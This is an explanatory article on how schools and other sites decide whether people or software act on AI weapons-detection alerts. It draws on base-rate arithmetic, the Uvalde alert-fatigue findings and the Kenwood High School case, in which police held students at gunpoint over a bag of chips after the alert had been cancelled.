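# Human control of lockdowns, police referrals and discipline after AI security alerts

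## What are AI security alerts, and what can follow from one?

An AI security alert is a message that a detection system sends when its software finds a possible weapon, threat or dangerous behaviour. Schools, hospitals, stadiums and transit agencies, especially in the United States, buy these systems to watch their cameras, screen people at entrances and scan what students write and read online. An alert has effects only through what people or machines do in response, such as locking down a building, sending police after someone or suspending a student. A child can end up in handcuffs because of a false alert, and people may die if staff dismiss a correct one, so every site with a detector has to decide who may act on its alerts and how much checking must come first.

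No US federal agency tracks these systems, so there is no exact count (Blad, 2026, *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*). In an EdWeek Research Center survey of school administrators between March and May 2026, 25% said they used AI to monitor cameras for threats or fights, and 21% had walk-through screening that finds weapons without a metal detector (Vilcarino, 2026, *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On*). At most 157 people answered that question, so the true shares could easily be seven points higher or lower. Schools can add detection software to cameras they already have, which helps explain the growth. SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* puts the share of American schools with cameras at 93%, and one Texas district pays $385 a year per camera for the software. Legislation may speed up adoption.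 In March 2026, at least three states were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools (Blad, 2026).

### What the detectors can and cannot perceive

Camera gun detection software analyses live video from a site's existing cameras. Omnilert, one large seller, has its product in more than 600 schools. Its *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes how the software looks for a human body in the frame, searches for a firearm close to that body, and then follows both through successive frames to assess whether someone is brandishing a gun.

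Detection depends on a clear view of the gun. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, tells customers that its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons, and that as a rule of thumb the object must fill at least 0.1% of the frame's pixels in adequate light. On an ordinary high-definition camera that is a patch about 45 pixels square. A California school district tested Omnilert's product in 2022 by having officers walk around with weapons. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* records that one car park camera produced no detections, although an officer held up a handgun well within the advertised range, and that another made its two detections only after the light improved. The software may have improved in the four years since, but no software can detect a gun that the camera does not show. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot a fellow student dead at Antioch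 High School in Nashville while Omnilert's system was running. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, in the magazine Undark, reports that the company said he had not brandished the pistol in view of any camera with gun detection switched on.

Walk-through scanners look for objects people carry under clothing or in bags. The best-known model, Evolv Express, surrounds each person with a low-frequency electromagnetic field, and its software assesses objects by their material, size and shape. Evolv says it screens 850,000 people a day in more than 1,500 school buildings. It also sells to hospitals. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) counts 70 new buyers in the second quarter of 2026, with growth in both education and healthcare. According to a federal complaint quoted by EFF, a digital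 rights group, the scanners detect only metal objects, so they can miss a weapon without metal and may flag a laptop. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, students hold their Chromebooks above their heads as they walk through so that staff can see what set off the sensor. Scanners do find guns, and in March 2026 Nashville police arrested a student after an AI detector picked out a loaded handgun in his backpack. But a scanner covers only one doorway, and in 2025 a student in Dallas shot and wounded four people after a classmate let him in through a side entrance.

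Gunshot sensors use microphones, sometimes with infrared sensors that pick up the muzzle flash, to detect a shot and estimate where it came from. They cannot detect an unfired gun or a knife, and fireworks can trigger false alerts. Omnilert, which sells a rival product, correctly objects that they alert a site only after the incident has escalated, but a confirmed shot also leaves much less doubt about whether to lock the doors.

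The last kind of detector scans what students read and write on school devices and accounts. Lightspeed Systems scans students' browsing on school-owned devices. One of its executives told Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*, that the software weighs the context of a student's actions because matching keywords would bring a "tremendous amount of false positives". Other products scan essays, emails and chat messages in school accounts. Such software has no tone of voice to go on, and it cannot tell for certain whether the account's owner typed the words or whether a violent line is a plan, a joke or a song lyric. It usually misses what a student writes on a private phone, in a private account. In a 2026 survey of school districts, Sogolytics found student safety-monitoring tools among the most common uses of AI in district operations, at 38%, behind cameras at 41%.

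### From video frame to decision

Baltimore County, Maryland, runs Omnilert on thousands of school cameras and has published its procedure for alerts. A camera sends its video to the software, which marks an object near someone's hand and gives it a score that estimates how likely it is to be a gun. If the score is below a threshold set by the site or the seller, nothing happens. If the score reaches the threshold, the image goes to a monitoring firm, in Baltimore County Omnilert's own staff, who look at it and either drop it or pass it on (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

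The alert then reaches the district, where trained employees in the Department of School Safety validate or cancel it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The department notifies the county police of validated alerts, and nobody should take further action on canceled ones. Principals and other staff receive the same notifications, but only for awareness. One office therefore both reviews the alert and decides how to respond. In other places, the reviewer works for a company in another state, and a principal or police dispatcher makes the decision.

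Sellers handle the steps between detection and response differently. At ZeroEyes, an analyst sees an image with a green box around the suspected gun and, according to the company, can enlarge and check it in under a second. The alert can go out three to five seconds after detection, and in one version of the service ZeroEyes calls 911 directly while notifying the site's security staff. Reviewers at VOLT AI, a Maryland firm, watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment. Omnilert lets customers do the first review, and its *Verification & Escalation* offers to deliver alerts to a customer's security centre "verified or unverified". Two districts with the same software may therefore have different numbers of people handling an alert before it reaches the police.

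### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alert with no real threat behind it. A miss is a real threat that produces no alert, or whose alert a reviewer wrongly rejects. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, because the detector catches more weapons but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas.

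In October 2022, an Evolv scanner at one school failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, which accused Evolv of overstating what its scanners could do. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. When the company released a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives, it warned that the scanner would still miss some and that customers might need more staff to handle the extra alarms. ZeroEyes deliberately tunes its software to catch as much as possible and relies on its analysts to throw out the resulting false alarms.

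Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real threat. It is usually far lower than people expect because real threats are so rare. Suppose 1,000 students walk through a scanner one morning and one of them has a gun. If the scanner catches 90% of guns and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it will produce about 50 false alarms and, probably, one true alert, so its precision is about 2%. On mornings when nobody brings a gun, its precision is zero. Probability scores can mislead for the same reason. According to a lawsuit, Omnilert's software gave a 90% probability that an object was a gun when it was a bag of crisps. Even if a detector's scores were well calibrated in testing, a 90% score does not mean that nine in ten such alerts will show a gun in a school where guns hardly ever appear.

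In Baltimore County, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to police. If the 96% figure held throughout, fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a warranted call. As Matthews points out, some of the forwarded alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so the precision of those alerts was not necessarily under 1%. Such figures depend on what counts as a real detection. ZeroEyes advertises over 1,000 dispatches for "actual weapons", but its spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 fake and real guns.

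Misses are harder to count, because a gun that stays in a backpack all day is never recorded. ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection* gives the company's results for the first ten months of 2026: more than 7 trillion video frames, 4,659 notifications to customers and over 160 people stopped by police or guards. These figures give an idea of how much the system discards, but they include no estimate of the guns it missed. The company does not claim that any of the stops prevented a shooting. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detector works in schools or elsewhere, so buyers largely have to trust vendors about miss rates.

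### Lockdown, police referral and discipline

In a lockdown, people stay behind locked doors, out of sight, until someone releases them. It has to start within seconds to do much good; the Antioch gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A mistaken lockdown affects everyone in the building, including young children who can't know it is a mistake. Staff can end it as soon as they learn of the mistake, although the fright may last much longer.

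Police referral means passing a person's name, conduct or location to police because of a suspected threat. The urgency depends on the threat: a man with a rifle in the car park requires officers at once, but a violent sentence in last week's essay leaves time to talk to the student who wrote it. A mistaken referral harms the person police come looking for and anyone nearby. In October 2025, officers drew their guns on a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County and handcuffed him because of an alert that safety staff had already cancelled. A dispatcher can call back a patrol car that is still on the road, but a referral is hard to reverse once officers arrive. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer, told Undark that detectors are legally "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines", meaning that an alert gives officials a legal reason to search someone.

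Discipline covers the school's own punishments, such as suspension and expulsion. It is never an emergency, so once staff have dealt with any danger, they can spend days finding out what happened. A wrongly suspended student misses lessons and has the suspension on their record. An appeal can clear the record, but the student has still missed the lessons. Researchers associate harsh early discipline with poorer results at school and more arrests later, and Black and Hispanic students receive a disproportionate share of it.

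The case for acting quickly is strongest for a lockdown, which is also the easiest of these actions to reverse. There is no reason to rush discipline. Police referral is difficult because it can be as urgent as a lockdown, but a mistake can do permanent harm within minutes.

### How much control a person keeps

With a human in the loop, a consequential action cannot start until a person approves it. Under Baltimore County's written procedure, for example, the safety office must validate an alert before it notifies police.

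With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a hospital's detector might lock the main entrance as soon as a score crosses the threshold, while a guard looking at the same image could unlock it.

In a fully automated system, nobody has to approve the response. Fire alarms already work this way, with a smoke detector setting off the bells and everyone walking out. Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, made this comparison for SecurityInfoWatch to warn against relying on AI alone, because schools get spurious fire alarms "fairly regularly". A needless armed response can do far more harm than a needless evacuation, which takes up half an hour of the school day.

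A single product can fit more than one of these descriptions, because each applies to one action. Omnilert promises that there is "always a human in the loop to verify gun detections". After a person verifies the image, its software can automatically call police and run a full lockdown from a script that the site wrote in advance. If the monitoring firm does the verifying and the script is set to run once the firm confirms a detection, nobody at the school or hospital needs to approve the lockdown.

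## Why not let an alert start the response by itself?

Guns are so rare in schools that nearly every automatic response would be unnecessary. Matthews reports that in Baltimore County, 96% of flags were filtered out and under 1% of forwarded alerts required police. At those rates, 10,000 flags produce about 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four calls to police. If every flag triggered a lockdown or a police call, more than 9,996 of the 10,000 responses would be unnecessary.

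Staff received thousands of alerts in the two years after the district bought the system, according to The Baltimore Banner. If "thousands" means only 2,000, and the 96% figure held throughout, the software would have raised about 50,000 flags. The district's 165 schools would then have averaged roughly three flags each per week, and about six alerts each per year after the monitoring staff's filtering.

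The software could still be working well. The district has 9,500 cameras, so on the same assumptions each camera raises a flag only once every four or five months. The false-alarm rate, which strictly means the share of harmless scenes that get flagged, must therefore be tiny. Nearly all the flags still come from harmless scenes, because the cameras film so many of them and so few guns.

The figure of under 1% isn't a count of guns either, because a call to police doesn't prove that a gun was present. Hoodline (2025) reported that officers went to the county's Parkville High School after an alert in November 2025 and found no weapon.

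A school that wanted automatic responses could set a higher threshold, which would produce far fewer flags but miss more guns. But even a very high score is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company tests its software on equal numbers of guns and harmless objects, and nine in ten of the objects that score 90% are guns. A score of 90% then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine. A real campus might have 10,000 phones, umbrellas and crisp packets in view for every gun. The odds would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, so fewer than one in 1,000 objects with that score would be a gun. A score of 99.9% would raise the chance only to about 9%.

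### When is it worth checking first?

Even though shootings are rare, a school might reasonably accept hundreds of needless lockdowns to prevent one death, because a needless lockdown does far less harm than a shooting. A simple comparison of expected harms helps to work out how many.

Let p be the chance that the threat is real, B the benefit of acting immediately if it is, and C the harm of acting on a false alarm. If the software acts at once, the expected net benefit is pB − (1 − p)C.

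Now suppose that a reviewer checks the alert first. The reviewer stops a share s of the false alarms, so the expected harm falls to (1 − p)(1 − s)C. But the reviewer also wrongly rejects a share m of the real threats, and for the rest the delay takes away D of the benefit, so the expected benefit falls to p(1 − m)(B − D). Subtracting one result from the other shows that checking first is better when

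(1 − p)sC > p[mB + (1 − m)D]

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost when the reviewer rejects a real threat or the response starts late.

If p = 0.01, s = 0.9, m = 0.02 and D = 0.1B, the left side is 0.891C and the right side is 0.00118B, so checking first is better unless B is more than about 755 times C. These numbers are invented, except for p, which roughly matches the upper limit for Baltimore County's forwarded alerts. Real reviewers may make many more mistakes than this example assumes, especially on images that a monitoring firm has already misjudged.

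The break-even point depends heavily on the quality of the alert and the urgency of the response. The cases below are also illustrative, with s fixed at 0.9 and m at 0.02.

| Case | Chance the threat is real (p) | Share of benefit lost to delay (D/B) | Acting at once wins if B exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded alert, as above | 1% | 10% | 755 × C |
| Raw flag from the software | 0.04% | 10% | 19,000 × C |
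| Forwarded alert, locking a door | 1% | 50% | 175 × C |
| Forwarded alert, sending armed officers | 1% | 2% | 2,250 × C |
| Alert followed by the sound of shots | 50% | 10% | 8 × C |

The 50% in the last row assumes that a camera alert and a gunshot sensor agree. A sensor alone may deserve much less trust. Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago's gunshot detection system produced 50,176 alerts classed as probable gunshots, according to WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*. The city's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime in only about 4,500 of them, or 9%. The share of real shots was probably higher, by an unknown amount, because people who fire a gun in the street can leave before police arrive.

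### Locking a door and sending armed officers

Counting only lost time gives a crude sense of how high a threshold 755 is. A false lockdown that takes an hour from each of 1,000 people uses up 1,000 hours. A child who dies 60 years early loses about 525,000 hours, so preventing one such death is worth about 525 false lockdowns. To reach 755, an immediate lockdown would have to save between one and two lives, on average, each time the threat was real.

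Most incidents with guns in schools are much less deadly than that. A national database lists 114 incidents in 2019 in which someone brandished or fired a gun at a school or a bullet hit the property. They left 24 people dead and 88 wounded, or about one death for every five incidents. Even if immediate lockdowns had prevented all the deaths, B would have been only about 110 times C, which is too low for every row of the table except the last. Including injuries would raise B, and accounting for how much worse an hour spent hiding from a gunman is than an hour lost would raise C. The estimate also depends on the year, because one massacre can outweigh a hundred lesser incidents. Still, an automatic lockdown of a whole school looks hard to justify on a camera alert alone, unless checking the alert takes so long that most of the benefit is lost.

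An outside door is different. If it locks by mistake and 20 people each wait a minute, C is 20 minutes. If locking it during a real attack had one chance in 50 of saving a life, B would be over 30,000 times C, which would justify locking the door on a raw flag.

But a human check is worth the delay before sending armed officers. Officers usually take several minutes to arrive, so a few seconds of checking reduces the benefit only slightly. A mistake can also do far more harm. In Chicago, a gunshot alert in March 2021 led to the fatal police shooting of a 13-year-old boy, PBS reports. A school could send officers at once and plan to call them off if the alert proved false, but it may not be able to. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Baltimore County's school district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say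 AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

Lockdowns and police responses are also harder to separate in practice than in a formula. A school in Montgomery, Alabama, locked down after someone mistook a student's phone for a gun, with no AI involved. According to SPLC (2020), a civil rights group that sued the district, officers and administrators searched two boys and the rest of their gym class, found no gun, and watched camera footage that showed one boy handing the other a phone. Officers still arrested both boys and interrogated them overnight in an adult jail for about 12 hours without parents or lawyers. If an automatic lockdown is likely to set off a search like this one, C should include the harm of the search.

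### The case for an automatic lockdown

People take time to recognize an attack and more time to respond. Texas State University's ALERRT Center, which trains police to respond to shootings, studied 54 attacks at schools between 2000 and 2025. About three-quarters involved a lockdown, but some of those lockdowns began only after the attack was effectively over, according to the Security Industry Association's *Texas State University’s ALERRT Center Releases Groundbreaking Research on Active Shooter Events* (2026). Software that had detected the gun could have started those lockdowns earlier.

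The person who sees the attacker first may also be unable to warn anyone. The attacker at the Covenant School in Nashville carried a long gun and two pistols and shot through glass side doors to get in. The first victim was a custodian who saw the break-in and tried to flee. Software monitoring a camera with a clear view of those doors might have detected the long gun before the first shot and raised the alarm without anyone having to reach safety first.

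Locked doors seem to work. In the ALERRT data, 69% of the attackers who got in used an unsecured door. SecurityInfoWatch's *Security Lessons Schools Can't Afford to Ignore* reports that no attacker broke through a solid, flush door with a working lock, and that all the successful break-ins involved shooting through glass. Another SecurityInfoWatch article on the study reports that the risk of casualties was three times as high where doors were unsecured. The security industry's trade association paid for the research, and schools that leave doors open may differ from others in ways that also affect casualties, but locks probably still make some difference.

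Human review can also be slow. In the Kenwood incident, Baltimore County staff took one to two minutes to review and cancel the alert, far longer than the 17 seconds the Antioch shooting lasted. If a gunman is already at the classroom door, a two-minute review could eliminate nearly all the benefit of a lockdown.

The argument for automatic lockdown is strongest where review is slow or nobody is on duty to do it. If a trained person can reliably review an image within five seconds, removing that person saves at most five seconds. Automating the order also helps little when most of the delay comes after it. If a principal orders a lockdown promptly but teachers then struggle with their keys, automating the locks might help more.

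Schools can get some of the benefit of an automatic lockdown without a detector by keeping classroom doors locked all the time. The doors are then already locked when an attack starts, whether or not a camera detects the gun. Schools that do this therefore have less to gain from an automatic lockdown.

### What a simulated school shooting found

The closest thing to an experimental test is a virtual-reality simulation that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsored in August 2020 (*SIMEX 20-6 After-Action Report*, CISA, 2020). In part of a virtual high school, 10 people played teachers and 20 played students, alongside about 300 computer-controlled students. One person played a student with a concealed handgun and 90 rounds. Each run began at 7:45 a.m., as students were arriving, and ended within seven minutes of the start of the attack, a limit based on police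 response times in real school shootings.

The researchers varied three things across 24 scored runs. A school resource officer was either on patrol or absent. Classroom doors either locked automatically when closed or took the teacher three to six seconds of uninterrupted work to lock, to imitate fumbling with a key. Teachers either could announce the danger over the loudspeakers themselves or had to go through the front office.

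With self-locking doors, an average of 4.7 of the ten classrooms ended up locked, compared with 2.8 with manual locks. At the end, 26% of students were either out of the building or in a locked room, compared with 18% with manual locks. Teachers hated the manual locks. One blamed a student who kept opening the door while the teacher was trying to lock it.

Yet the self-locking doors did not significantly reduce casualties. The shooter adapted by checking whether the doors were self-locking, posing as an ordinary student and getting into a classroom before the teacher shut the door. In two runs he closed the self-locking door behind him and killed everyone inside. Attackers are often students at the school, so this is a serious weakness in any lockdown, and a faster lockdown could shut people in with the attacker.

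Letting teachers make announcements had no significant effect on casualties, the number of students who reached safety or how quickly classrooms locked. One officer complained that by the time reports were relayed through the front office, the shooter had moved through two more hallways. But the shooter also heard the announcements over the loudspeakers and used them to avoid the officer. An automatic system that broadcast the shooter's position to everyone could help the shooter in the same way.

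Having an officer present made the biggest difference. Casualties averaged 7% of the school's population with an officer and 13% without one, even though the shooter killed the officer in 11 of 12 runs. The researchers attribute the benefit to how the officer's presence changed everyone else's behavior. Teachers closed their doors when they saw the officer nearby, and the shooter saved ammunition for a confrontation.

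This is limited evidence for a school considering automatic lockdown, because no AI detector was involved and no run tested a lockdown that started without a person. The doors locked themselves, but the teacher still decided whether to close them. Participants also knew that a shooting was likely, and the organisers had to tell teachers not to lock up before they saw a threat. One man played the shooter in all the scored runs, under instructions not to enter or fire into locked rooms. Casualties might have been different with another attacker, and 24 runs could easily miss a modest effect.

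The scored runs had no false alarms, which is the experiment's biggest gap for deciding between acting and checking. The organisers staged a few surprise runs, including a normal day and one with gunshot noise and no gunman, but left them out of the scored results. We can therefore learn something about B from the experiment, but almost nothing about C. CISA recommended that schools consider keeping classroom doors locked, or installing technology that locks them all once somebody has issued a lockdown, but it did not recommend letting a detector issue the lockdown.

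### Repeated alarms and the Uvalde attack

False alarms can also make people slower to respond to a real one. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022) reports that the school had begun using an alert app called Raptor that February. Between then and the attack, the school had 47 alerts to secure the building or lock down, about 90% of them for "bailouts", according to The Hill. A bailout was a police chase, usually of a vehicle carrying migrants, that ended with the passengers running away.

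That is about three alerts a week. A Texas House committee that investigated the attack concluded that frequent lockdowns may have contributed to a "diminished sense of vigilance" about security alerts, Education Week (2022) reported. Some staff did not at first take the alert about the gunman seriously, according to Campus Safety's *Uvalde Preliminary Report Details ‘Systemic Failures’ in School Shooting Response*.

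People sent these alerts, and most were about a real chase nearby. Chases had sometimes run through car parks close to schools. But no bailout had caused a safety incident in a Uvalde school, so staff had learned that an alert usually didn't mean they were in danger. Staff at any school would learn the same from a detector that kept locking down the school over umbrellas. On the rough assumptions used earlier, Baltimore County's unfiltered flags would have come about as often as Robb Elementary's alerts.

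Fatigue was one of several failures that day, and the committee could not measure its effect separately. The committee concluded that poor Wi-Fi probably delayed the alert (KSAT, 2022). Some staff had their phones switched off or weren't carrying them (The Texas Tribune, 2022). These failures are a reason for some automation, because a lock that responds to a central signal does not depend on a teacher reading a phone, though the lock itself still has to work. The door through which the gunman probably entered had a faulty lock that staff had reported and nobody had repaired. The school had also suggested that substitute teachers without keys get around the locks, so a rule that doors must always be locked may not be enough.

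Fatigue can change the result of the expected-cost comparison. Suppose repeated false lockdowns reduce the benefit of an automatic lockdown by a share f, because some teachers no longer hurry to lock their doors, and suppose a reviewer stops enough false alarms to prevent this. Checking first is then better whenever fB exceeds mB + (1 − m)D, however small C is. In the worked example, f needs to be only 11.8%. If one teacher in eight ignored the alarm and the benefit fell in proportion, an automatic lockdown would be the worse choice even if false lockdowns did no other harm.

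A school may also give up on the detector. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off its Wi-AI system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Some errors were to be expected, since the school had agreed to help train the product. But a detector that is switched off misses every gun, and a site that acts automatically on each alert will probably switch its detector off sooner than one that quietly filters them.

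### Automating only the reversible steps

A site can set a separate rule for each response to an alert, and probably should, because the responses differ in urgency and in the harm they can do. When Omnilert announced its contract with Baltimore County, it grouped locking doors, notifying police and sending alerts together as a "series of automated responses".

In a graduated response, software takes reversible steps that cause little disruption as soon as the score crosses the threshold. It can lock the outside doors to people coming in while still letting people leave, save the footage and show a reviewer the live video. If the reviewer sees a crisp packet, the doors unlock and most people in the building never know anything happened. If the reviewer sees a gun, the decision-maker can order a full lockdown and call police, and software can then lock the classrooms and make the announcement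 faster than people could. Staff establish what happened before they discipline anyone.

An automatic response should be quiet, because people who receive a mild alert three times a week can become as tired of it as of a severe one. Raptor already had a milder "secure" alert, which in American schools normally means locking the outside doors while lessons continue, but it still went to staff phones, and those alerts were among the 47. An automatic lock that needs nothing from teachers avoids that fatigue, since it works just as well after 50 false alarms.

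Reversible steps can still hurt people. At 7:45 in the morning many students are outside, and if the gunman is in the car park, locking the doors shuts them out with him. A site could exempt arrival and departure times, or let a guard at the entrance override the lock, but either choice gives up some protection against a gunman trying to get in. The calculation that favoured automatic locking assumed that a mistake makes 20 people lose a minute each. During a real attack, locking a crowd outside could get people killed, and that loss would have to be subtracted from B.

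Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens if no reviewer answers. If the alert lapses, a gun that the software correctly detected gets no response. If it goes straight to police, a false alarm caused by a reflection can send armed officers at night to a building where only a cleaner is working. A more cautious rule would keep the outside doors locked, call the next person on the list, and lock down the whole building without approval only if a second source, such as a gunshot sensor or a panic button, also indicates an attack.

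Cancelling an alert has to undo everything the alert started, including what people believe. Doors can be unlocked on command, but someone who has seen a picture of a supposed gun may keep acting on it. The principal of Kenwood High School did so 11 minutes after safety staff had cancelled the alert.

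## Why did police come to Kenwood High School after the alert was cancelled?

Police came because the principal reported the alert to a school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, 11 minutes after safety staff cancelled it. The resource officer called the local precinct, which sent armed officers, and they did not learn of the cancellation in time.

Most of the public evidence comes from the school district's own timeline, an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, and a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's allegations.

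### The evening of 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. Their coach had given them Doritos. Allen told The Banner that he finished his and put the bag in his pocket.

Omnilert sent an alert at 7:04 p.m., after its software flagged something in Allen's hand and its monitoring staff looked at the image and thought it closely resembled a gun. They sent the district the image, a short video and the camera's location.

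By 7:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools lists them as its executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and the Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator with the county police. The police department was therefore involved in cancelling the alert 17 minutes before its officers arrived.

The principal contacted the resource officer at 7:17. According to the complaint, as described in Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), she sent a text message and a screenshot of Allen holding the bag, and the officer forwarded the screenshot to the police department. According to the district's timeline, the first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", although the screenshot showed only an object that might be a gun.

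The district and the students give slightly different times.

| Event | District's timeline | Students' complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert sends the alert | 7:04 p.m. | About 7:05 p.m. |
| Staff cancel it | 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Within two minutes |
| Principal contacts the resource officer | 7:17 p.m. | More than ten minutes after the cancellation |
| Police arrive | First officer at 7:23 p.m. | Six cruisers by 7:21 p.m. |

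The differences between the two accounts hardly matter, because in both the principal had more than ten minutes to see the cancellation, and somebody then had about four to six minutes to call the police cars back.

Body camera footage shows officers approaching the students with guns drawn, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). Simpson (2026) reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* that, according to the complaint, six or more police cars and eight officers responded, several of them with guns drawn. Allen remembered about eight cars, and his grandfather spoke of eight guns. Accounts differ on how many students police handcuffed. A week after the incident, the Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, wrote that officers handcuffed Allen and held other students at gunpoint. The students now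 allege that officers ordered all four of them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The officers found no weapon. They showed Allen the image from the alert, and he told The Banner that "in no sort of way did that look like a gun". According to the complaint, one officer said "It's the Omnilert", and another thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

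The students also quote a message the principal sent to staff afterwards. She told them not to worry, because the resource officer had "had patrol car roll through" and the object was only a bag of chips. Four laughing emojis followed. The students' lawyers say she was making light of what happened. The message may also mean that she expected one car to drive past and did not realise her earlier message could lead to an armed stop.

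Allen told the Baltimore television station Fox 45 that he had wondered whether the officers were going to kill him. The Banner reported that a month after the incident, he was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. One of the students' lawyers says all four have flashbacks and nightmares.

### How the cancellation failed to stop the response

The inspector general investigated after several people complained about the system. The findings, published in November 2025, included several weaknesses, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the stop.

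The alert went to too many people, five from the school district and ten from the county police. If the three reviewers were among these 15, the other 12 had a picture of a supposed gun and no assigned part in deciding what to do about it. If each of the 12 had a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the picture, the chance that at least one would do so was about 22%, compared with 4% if only two people had received it. The 2% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people make these mistakes independently, but the risk does grow with the number of recipients.

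Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert too but sends its alerts only to the district's security team, so a principal there would not have had a cancelled alert to pass on. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. Stoddard also said that the district had had no false positives, but he described contacting the parents of flagged students who turned out to be playing with toy weapons. An alert about a toy is still a false alarm if nobody was in danger. Charles County's district is also much smaller than Kenwood's.

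The principal's role was also unclear. The district says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes", but a message that someone on campus may have a gun is hard to read as background information. The district also changed its account of the rule. Its spokesperson first told The Banner that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer. By Thursday morning, three days after the incident, the spokesperson said that administrators should work directly with the central security office. If the district could misstate its own rule to a newspaper, a principal could easily get it wrong while looking at what seemed to be a gun.

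The cancellation was easy to miss on a phone. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand this way "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff, and hearing from police that they had cleared the grounds. The students allege that she took no steps to find out whether the alert was still active. Both accounts could be partly true if she contacted the resource officer before trying to reach safety staff, but the published findings do not establish which she did first. In either case, she contacted the resource officer before anyone had confirmed the alert to her.

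If she did send a screenshot, the people who received it were even less likely to spot the error, because a screenshot in a text message does not change when Omnilert updates the alert's status in its own system.

Training may not have prepared staff to handle a cancelled alert. The district told investigators that administrators and principals had in-person training before the system went live, but it could not produce attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify the claim. The inspector general also found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given nobody individual training.

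Finally, the report reached police without going through the reviewers. The principal went to the resource officer instead of leaving the call to the Department of School Safety, and the officer called the precinct because school was over. During the school day, a resource officer might have gone outside to look at the students first.

County police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a fair defence of the officers who went to the school, but it doesn't explain why the department gave them bad information. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. If so, up to ten people in the police department had already been told there was no gun when the precinct sent officers to look for one.

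### What set off the detector, and whether race played a part

The inspector general attributed the alert to Allen's hand movement, "including its position and angle". Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers at an angle. He may have been putting the bag away, although investigators did not say so. Matthews said the object's reflectiveness also contributed. Omnilert similarly cited the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it.

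The findings include the odd statement that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", which concerns the features the software responded to. The alert was a false alarm whether the software responded to the bag or to the hand around it, because there was no gun.

Some complaints to the inspector general alleged that the software picks out disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyses only a moving object and not a person's race or gender.

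This reasoning rules out only one kind of bias. Software that has no information about race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, for example if it was trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned hands. To check for this, investigators would need to compare how often the software wrongly flags Black and white students in similar conditions, and the published accounts of the findings mention no such comparison. A single false alarm can't show that the software is biased either.

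Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding. He told WMAR he thinks the system would flag a Black person walking a dog on school grounds but not a white woman doing the same. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white. Inspecting the software cannot answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgment.

The Public Justice Center made a similar argument before the inspector general reported, blaming the stop on adults' "extreme reactions to the behavior of Black students". It pointed out that Black students make up 39% of the district's enrolment but receive 62% of its suspensions, and that police in the county's schools arrest them at 2.7 times the rate of white students. These figures cannot show why the principal sent the message, but they make it reasonable to examine the human decisions for bias as closely as the detector.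 The group called for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions.

### What the district changed

The inspector general recommended that the district's safety office review how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff open alerts in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format, and that school executives and county police receive training on the alert procedure twice a year.

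The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November 2025. The police department took part in retraining and reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedure. Administrators with concerns about an alert must now contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools.

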